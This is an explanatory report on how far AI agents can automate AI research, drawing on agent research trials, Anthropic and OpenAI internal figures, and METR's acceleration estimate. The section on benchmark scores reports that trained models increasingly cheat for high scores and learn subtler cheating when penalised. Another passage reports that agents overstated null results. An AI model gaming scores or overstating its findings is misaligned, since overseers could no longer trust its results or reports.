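Reinforcement learning needs a score soon after each attempt, and some of the most important decisions in science don't get one. In *Terence Tao*, Patel introduces a conversation with the mathematician by pointing out that it can take decades or even millennia to confirm a correct idea. When Copernicus proposed that the planets travel around the Sun in circles, his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, so a program that scored astronomers on accuracy would have rewarded the wrong theory.

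Elegance would have been no better as a guide. Tao describes how Johannes Kepler noticed that the six known planets had five gaps between them, and that there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube. Kepler thought the solids fitted between the planets' orbits, and he found the idea beautiful, but it was wrong. He eventually discovered that the planets move in ellipses by working through years of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's careful observations.

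Patel thinks the better theory survived its difficult early years partly because of judgement that nobody understands well enough to describe, let alone turn into a training score. AI research has similar cases on a shorter timescale. The transformer brings only small gains in small models, so a program that ranked ideas using small experiments might have placed it below designs that turned out to be worse.

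This supports the view that AI will remain uneven, with great skill at proofs and poor judgement about research. Patel, introducing his recent conversation with Grant Sanderson, calls the landscape "jagged" even within mathematics, and AlphaProof's difficulty with combinatorics is an example. If practice doesn't always transfer from algebra to combinatorics, we shouldn't assume it will transfer to choosing experiments.

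But human researchers learn judgement from their teachers' reactions, from reading about past successes and failures, and from projects that work or fail within a year or two, so they don't have to wait a century to see who was right. A model has read about far more of those successes and failures than any person has. Developers could also turn some of this history into practice problems with checkable answers, for example by describing two ideas that researchers once tried and asking the model to predict which worked better. This would train one part of judgement, but it would not teach the model to recognise a good idea unlike anything in the records, and the difficulty AI agents have with novel ideas may limit them here.

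### Christiano's comparison with mathematics

Paul Christiano expects AI to advance AI research as it has advanced mathematics. According to BetaKit, he argued in his second Hinton Lecture that the advances AI made possible in mathematics during October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He called this a warning and asked "what if the same thing happened in machine learning". He thinks the two fields are alike in many ways, and that machine learning, though messier, gets more attention and investment because automating AI research is a major goal of the leading companies.

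His comparison of one month with ten years is a judgement, since there is no agreed way to measure mathematical progress. The number of results is large. OpenAI alone released 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model that month, according to the links Shapira lists. But a few deep results could matter more than hundreds of minor ones, and mathematicians will need time to find out what these papers contain.

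The speed of the change supports Christiano. In July 2024, AlphaProof needed days to solve problems that contestants get a few hours to solve. A year later, general models won gold within the time limit, and about 14 months after that, OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes. Anyone who concluded from AlphaProof in 2024 that AI could do competition problems but not research mathematics would soon have been wrong.

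AI has also improved at work outside mathematics. Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. Infobae reports him saying that AI systems now complete about 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year ago. That increase is strong evidence that progress isn't confined to proofs. But it doesn't show that mathematical training caused the improvement, because developers may have trained their models on similar jobs. The benchmark also doesn't test whether AI systems can choose what to work on, because the client has already decided that.

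Most famous problems in mathematics have the same advantage, because people have already posed them. Erdős posed the unit distance conjecture, and the Clay institute chose the Millennium problems. AI has clearly automated a large part of solving the problems that people pose. If machine learning goes the same way, copies of a model will be extremely good at tasks such as "make this training run cheaper", while people may still choose the tasks. This would fall short of Christiano's full forecast, but it could be enough to start the software feedback loop.

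Christiano doesn't think an AI needs much experience of the outside world to become dangerous. In Patel's summary of his view, even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. Most AI research also happens in data centres, so an AI that studies AI can run its experiments on the same kind of computer it runs on, without waiting for a laboratory as an AI biologist must. In this respect machine learning is closer to mathematics than most sciences are.

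### How much of AI research can a program check?

AI research tasks range from those nearly as easy to check as a proof to those that nobody can check at all.

| Task | How to check the result | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a program faster | Time it and compare its output | Tests may miss rare errors |
| Make training cheaper | Train models with and without the change | Each test uses compute, and the gain may disappear in larger models |
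| Raise a benchmark score | Run the benchmark | The model may learn the test without the broader skill |
| Make a model's advice more useful | Ask people or other models to judge it | Good-sounding advice may be wrong |
| Choose a research direction | Wait for the results | Nobody sees what the other directions would have produced |

Skill at proofs is directly useful for the first task. A proof can show that a faster program always gives the same output as the original, which testing can't guarantee. Shapira links to an announcement that Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify the code behind the messaging service Signal. The same technique could prevent some bugs in the software that trains AI.

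However, a theorem about computing doesn't necessarily make computers faster. therandomarchivist reports a claim that OpenAI's models have found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, and wonders whether this will help AI improve itself, since AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become larger without limit. The known methods with the lowest exponents have been useless in practice because they are only faster for matrices far larger than any computer can handle.

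Cheaper training is the most important of the measurable goals, but measuring it takes much longer than checking a proof. AlphaProof's main training used 80,000 chip-days for about 80 million statements, an average of 86 seconds of chip time per statement. If a model practised AI research on the same scale, and each attempt required a training run that kept one chip busy for a day, the 80 million runs would take 4,000 chips about 55 years. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would need about seven weeks if it did nothing else. A one-day run on one chip is also tiny compared with the runs that produce leading models.

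Training results are also noisy. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values can end with slightly different scores. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of half a point, and 1,000 copies each test a change that makes no difference. The best of the 1,000 will appear to improve the score by about 1.6 points. A careless company could easily adopt a useless change this way, whereas Lean would never accept a false proof, however many were tried. Repeating the best few experiments mostly avoids this problem and takes only a little more compute.

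Copies that try to raise a benchmark score may find ways to do so without making a better model, and repeating the benchmark won't fix this. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is a greater danger for advice and research plans than for making code faster, because their quality is harder to score exactly.

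Developers can ask other AI models to judge work that a program can't check. They may soon have little choice if, as Christiano told journalists, large parts of AI development will become extremely hard for people to follow. A company can copy AI judges as easily as AI researchers, but shared blind spots would limit how much the extra judges help.

There is no score that identifies the best research direction in advance, but how much this matters depends on how much compute each experiment takes. A company with enough compute to test a thousand ideas doesn't need to know which is best before it starts. If it has only enough for three large training runs a year, it has to choose three of the thousand. Running more copies would add more ideas to the list, which makes that choice harder.

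## AI agents carrying out whole research projects

An agent that takes on a whole research project has to choose an approach, run the experiments and judge the results. Several groups had agents do this in 2026 and compared the results with human work. The agents could do the engineering, and they did best when a program could score the result. They were much weaker at having new ideas and at abandoning bad ones. Adding agents produced more papers, but nobody has shown that it produced better ideas.

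### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, which it couldn't answer by looking up the results. They then asked researchers who had written that paper, and had spent months on the question, to review the agent's work.

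One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips, and access to the open web. It could also start helper agents.

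The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Engineering didn't hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The agents' first hypotheses even resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

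Both agents responded badly when early experiments gave poor results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It used its remaining time, more than 100 hours, to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

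Another copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts, never accepted one, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. But the agents treated serious and trivial objections alike, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a mode where several agents work together. This time the agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. They improved on the earlier attempt by finding real data to test on but, like the earlier agents, produced nothing new enough to publish.

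Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. An agent that succeeds half the time would still fail at both a quarter of the time. The scores are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

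Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their interpretation. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do AI research. According to MINT Research, Arvind Narayanan, one of the team's leaders, is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on AI agents' judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

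Running more copies might have helped with one of the failures, which was giving up on a good idea too early. A single agent that does this can't easily recover, but among a thousand agents a few might persist with the idea. A thousand runs would cost at most $3 million for the model, plus the cost of chips for experiments. Finding the good paper afterwards would be difficult. The AI reviewer was right to reject every draft it saw, but that doesn't show it would accept a good one. A separate reviewing tool recommended accepting some of the early drafts.

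Sending the papers to a conference wouldn't solve this. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But human reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

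### Agent alphaXiv

A much larger trial, Agent alphaXiv, ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). In it, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies. Times Higher Education reports that each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication while exchanging criticism and code with the others.

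The agents in Agent alphaXiv sent about 9,500 messages over 12 weeks, or roughly ten each. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent sent about 270 on average in less than four days. Agent alphaXiv was therefore closer to many separate researchers who sometimes commented on each other's work than to one big team.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, gives the average scores out of 10:

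| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents scored far higher than people for rigor and only slightly lower for originality. But in the same study, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

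The judges may have been poor at scoring novelty. Their average scores for novelty and significance all lie between 7.0 and 7.5, so they may have given most papers about the same score. A yes-or-no question would separate the papers more sharply. The 89% may also overstate how new the human authors' work is, because they have good reason to present it as new to get it published.

The rigour scores are also doubtful, because a paper can describe a careful experiment but depend on faulty code, which a judge who reads only the text won't notice. According to Times Higher Education, the study found that agents often overstated null results (results that show no effect) and overlooked errors in code when they were assessed on the text alone. These findings are hard to reconcile with a score of 9.32 for matching claims to evidence.

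Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms were followed up by rerunning the code and checking the data, the main conclusion was overturned in 77 of 156 cases. It doesn't specify whether this was the conclusion of the paper or of its critic. Because these were disputed cases, the result doesn't show that half of all the studies were wrong, but it does mean that reading the papers was a poor way to settle the disputes.

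One laboratory responded by starting a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers reran experiments and caught mistakes that reading alone had missed. Agents in the trial also found significant errors in papers people had published. This seems a promising use for many copies, since each can check a different paper, and rerunning the code often gives a clear answer.

People still chose the broad research themes and the models, supplied the computing power and set the budgets. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open models and make minor variations on existing benchmarks. After the trial, people had to work out which findings deserved attention.

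The laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, and nobody has fully verified those reports. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it covered only research that agents could do on a computer. It predicts that better models will make fewer coding errors, but concludes that "formulating original scientific questions" still depends on people.

### Research with a measurable target

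Agents have compared much better with people when researchers could measure success. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that agents had mitigated all ten failures they were asked to work on. On seven, the agents did better than ideas from 28 human researchers.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison between agents and people. A project's result depends not only on the initial idea but also on how well someone carries it out and whether they can revise it after a bad test. A fair contest would give both sides the same time, compute and opportunity to improve their work. Seven wins out of ten is also a modest lead. If the two sides were equally good, the agents would win at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time.

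The success on all ten is stronger evidence that agents can do useful research once somebody has defined the target. A measurable target helps where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. If a method doesn't reduce the failure it targets, the score shows it, and the agent can try something else without judging whether its work is interesting.

Kirgis and colleagues list other results of this kind. Agents have beaten a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Agents working in parallel also beat a limited human baseline at finding better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. In July 2026 the company Weco had an agent spend eight days improving the tools and instructions of an automated research system, keeping the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

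*Scientist World* (2026) applies the same principle to methods that agents invent. It scores an agent by how far its method improves on the human researchers' method in real experiments. Using experiments instead of a reviewer's opinion avoids rewarding ideas that merely sound good. But this doesn't answer Cindy Wu's objection that somebody first has to choose a score worth improving.

### Biology and physics laboratories

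Experiments provide a natural check on hypotheses in biology and physics, but someone usually has to carry them out by hand. *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (Moran, 2026) describes two papers published in Nature on 19 May 2026 as real-world demonstrations of how autonomous agents could disrupt biomedical research. Two well-known systems from 2025 show how much people have contributed to such work.

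Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. People asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells in the retina clear away debris and proposed drugs to test. People did all the laboratory work, testing the drugs on cells, and Robin used the results to suggest further drugs. One of these, an existing eye drug called ripasudil, worked well in cells, but that is far from showing that it helps patients.

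Google's AI co-scientist uses a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists give it a goal and decide which suggestions to test. In one trial, its leading hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched a result that a team at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. The trial resembles Kirgis and colleagues' method but had a better result. However, the system had received an earlier paper by the same team that pointed towards the answer, so it is hard to say how much of the hypothesis the system generated independently.

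Agents have begun to operate instruments too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that agents ran on tiny structured materials at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. People set the objectives and changed them during the work. The researchers used complete records of the conversations to trace who had contributed to each decision. About half of the decisions drew on another participant's input, and 59 to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. The participants included people as well as agents, so these figures don't measure how well the agents would have done alone.

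The agents in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) had more freedom. They chose the research question, did the theory, ran the experiment and assessed the result. People had built the apparatus and set safety limits on its use. This is one of the few cases in which agents chose the question, but their choice was limited because the project was a calibration study and the equipment had already determined most of what they could investigate.

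### More papers or more new ideas?

The studies differ in how much the agents had to decide and in how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded.

| Study | Who set the goal | Main test of success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ten failures | People | Measured improvement | Success on all ten |
| Robin | People | Laboratory tests on cells | A promising drug |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Reviews by the original authors | Two rejections |
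| Agent alphaXiv | People chose themes, agents chose hypotheses | AI judges | High rigour scores, few new concepts |

People set the goals for both Anthropic's agents and those of Kirgis and colleagues, so being given a goal wasn't enough. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic's agents had a measurable target. That may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks and models also differed, and some of Anthropic's ten problems may have been easier than a NeurIPS paper. A better test would give the same agents the same research question with and without a reliable score.

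None of these studies compared a few agents with many on the same projects, so they can't show whether extra agents made the ideas more original. Agent alphaXiv does show that agents can produce several new ideas even if most of their studies contain none. The 35 laboratories averaged 27 studies each. If the 20% figure applies to all of them, about five of each laboratory's 27 studies introduced something new. To match that at the human rate of 89%, a human laboratory would need to publish six papers in 12 weeks, and many publish fewer.

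By that count, a team of agents could outperform a human team even on new concepts by writing more papers. But the count gives a minor new benchmark the same weight as a new way to train models. Someone would also have to read all 27 papers to find the five with new concepts, and the results in some of those five may depend on a bug.

The number of distinct ideas also grows more slowly than the number of attempts. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 per topic were left. If a company assigned one agent to each of 4,000 ideas generated this way, it would have about 20 agents per distinct idea.

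Experts who didn't know the source rated the best of those AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. A 2025 follow-up may explain why this seems to contradict the results from Agent alphaXiv. Si and his colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, and reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Some of the ideas that had looked original were apparently ones nobody had tried because they didn't work very well.

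Developers can try to make their agents less alike. In Station, a research environment described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), six agents run on models from three companies and begin with different research styles, such as analytical or creative. An agent that leaves can write its successor's role, so the new agent can continue its line of work. Mixing models and styles could produce a wider range of ideas than running six copies of one model, but the benefit may be limited because the earlier studies found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

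## Records from companies that use AI in their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI already run thousands of copies of their models on their own research, so their records come closest to a direct test of whether those copies can outperform the team that built them. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents work more hours than its research staff. People still decide what to work on. Progress has sped up much less than the amount of work has grown. The best estimate, which covers only Anthropic, is that its models improve about twice as fast as before.

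Nearly all the figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude. The remaining code includes some lines that Claude wrote and some that other programs generated, so people probably wrote less than a fifth of the total.

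Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. For example, a model may write 300 lines where a careful programmer would write 100. Neither of Anthropic's counts comes with an outside check.

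Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is three times as many as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. At $11 per agent-hour, one of the earlier estimates for GPT-6 Astra, they would cost about $8 million a day at customers' prices if they were all writing all the time. These agents have many different tasks, so they are more like a workforce than a single team. It is unclear from Anthropic's count how many were waiting for a program to finish or redoing another agent's work.

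The figure of 26% comes from a different measurement, which Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. The levels that matter most here are:

- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
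- AL5: AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude is leading if, for example, an engineer only asks it to find out why training runs keep crashing and checks the solution at the end. It is collaborating if the engineer tells it which function to change and then asks for corrections. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

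Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without those records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the company gets it done. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of the staff's time and now take none. If the other tasks take as long as before, the staff would finish everything in 74% of the original time, or 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with those other tasks would increase the speed-up, but the index doesn't show by how much.

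### Claude's judgement about what to do next

Anthropic has tested Claude on choosing the next step in a research session, a task that is harder to automate than coding. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether that suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time.

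However, Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore be a useful second opinion when a researcher is going wrong, but replacing the researcher would also lose many good decisions. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have missed the same problems as the models it judged.

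Claude does far better when the goal is fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training would become 52 times as fast. Still, Claude has far outperformed a skilled person at one well-defined part of AI research.

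### Is Anthropic's research getting faster?

Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI.

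These polls are poor evidence. In a 2025 trial by METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much they help. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

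METR then tried to measure the speed-up directly. For 11 weeks between August and October, its researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

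METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

This helps to reconcile METR's result with what Anthropic had published. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. A 1.9-fold speed-up with 80% of the acceleration due to AI is less than a doubling due to AI, but the estimate is uncertain enough that AI's true contribution could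 be more than a doubling.

METR acknowledges several other weaknesses in the estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It says the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

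There are other possible explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. Naam thinks much of it came from catching up with competitors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That could be true even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed.

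Readers can't resolve this from METR's published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the removed details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

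METR is somewhat independent of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Its estimate is therefore more credible than the staff polls, but outsiders have to trust its judgement more than they should.

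Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that copies are replacing Anthropic's researchers. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but says it has no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

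### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to train larger versions.

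By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend an hour on a task that would take a person five minutes, or on one that would take a day.

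OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Patel's valuation of a software engineer implies $125 an hour, or $1,000 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI pays less for inference than customers do, but it still appears willing to spend heavily on agents for the people who use them most.

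The agents often need human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a clear outcome, and to estimate how long each task would take a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 80% of tasks of that length, for example, they would have done fewer than 40% of all tasks of that length without help.

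OpenAI's agents are more reliable on short tasks, but still not reliable enough for long chains of them. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reports that the agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, and one failure would ruin it, an agent would finish it only 22% of the time. An agent can notice some failures and try again, so its chances may be better, but many research mistakes are hard to notice.

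Naam estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's programming benchmark, Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person about three hours. Naam's estimate from a November OpenAI update is 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He reports about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

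Part of that gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied to OpenAI's tasks, the remaining gap would be about threefold, which is still large but would close after fewer than two doublings. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the figures of 15 and 16 minutes don't prove that the agents stopped improving.

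OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results. In January the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Researchers had also begun to ask one another for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

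So copies of the AI have already taken over some of the team's work, but very little of the planning. Their share of the planning is hard to judge from the amount of text, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a project may save a month of work.

### Where the extra activity is lost

The increases below cover different periods, and the figure from Anthropic's polls compares work with and without AI. They still show how much the answer depends on the measure.

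| Measure | Increase |
| --- | ---: |
| Tokens used per OpenAI researcher, according to Naam | 124 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, according to METR | about 2 times |
| Experiments per OpenAI researcher, according to Naam | 1.6 times |

Naam uses the first and last rows to argue that more AI activity brings much smaller gains in useful work. Neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's post, so both presumably come from its charts. OpenAI does report in the text that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. It adds that its available compute grew significantly over that time, which may explain some or all of the 1.6-fold increase.

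The 124-fold increase in agent use exaggerates the contrast with the 1.6-fold increase in experiments, because researchers had used agents so little before. Someone who goes from five minutes of agent time a day to ten hours has increased it 120-fold but added only a little more than one workday. OpenAI's runtime figures allow a better comparison. If agents did almost nothing at the start and now run for 3.1 workdays per human workday, the total hours worked by humans and agents have risen about fourfold. Experiments still increased much less than that, but the gap is far smaller than the 124-fold figure implies.

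Suppose a team writes ten changes to its training method each week, with enough chips to test all ten and enough time to study the results. Agents then raise the number of changes to 80 a week. The company buys more chips, but can still test only 20 changes, and the researchers, with AI help, can study only 16 results. Each week, 60 changes are left untested and four test results are left unstudied. The team now completes 1.6 times as much as before, although it writes eight times as much code. A hundred times as many agents would make no difference unless they could also review the results or reduce the compute that each test needs.

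There is good evidence that chips are scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers quickly assigned more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, so they evidently had other experiments ready to run. A laboratory with chips to spare would have had less reason to move so quickly.

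Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

The extra work may also be less valuable than the original work. A sensible team tests its most promising ideas first, so in the example above, the six extra changes will probably improve the model less than the first ten. Agents can take on jobs that nobody had considered worth the time. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have spent four years on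 those fixes without Claude, so it didn't gain four years of progress towards a better model.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites, shows how large individual gains can produce a small overall gain. If AI makes a share s of the work m times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/m)

times as fast. Suppose Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive, but only on half of what it takes to build a better model. The whole process then becomes 1.85 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. If they were that productive on 90% of the work, the speed-up would be 5.7-fold.

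### Software firms outside AI development

Ordinary software companies are a useful comparison because most don't need thousands of chips to test a change. If they also produce far more code than finished software, a shortage of chips can't fully explain the gap.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases, or new published versions, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A release can contain many changes or few, so counting releases may miss some improvements. But people also have to decide what belongs in a new version, make sure its parts work together and persuade others to use it, and faster coding doesn't speed up all of that.

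Some of the extra code also creates work later. In 2025, Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor's programming tool with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Their code remained more complicated, and automatic checking tools continued to give more warnings about possible defects in it. The researchers found that these problems contributed to the later slowdown. The AI models in that study are now old, and Anthropic says many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as their own. If they are right, AI-written code probably creates less later work now.

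AI developers have one advantage over these firms, because a method that cuts training costs by 10% is useful as soon as it works, while a new app is worth little if nobody downloads it. The disappointing download figures are therefore weak evidence about AI research. The gap between coding and releases is more relevant, because an AI company also has to combine many separate changes into one model and check whether they still help together.
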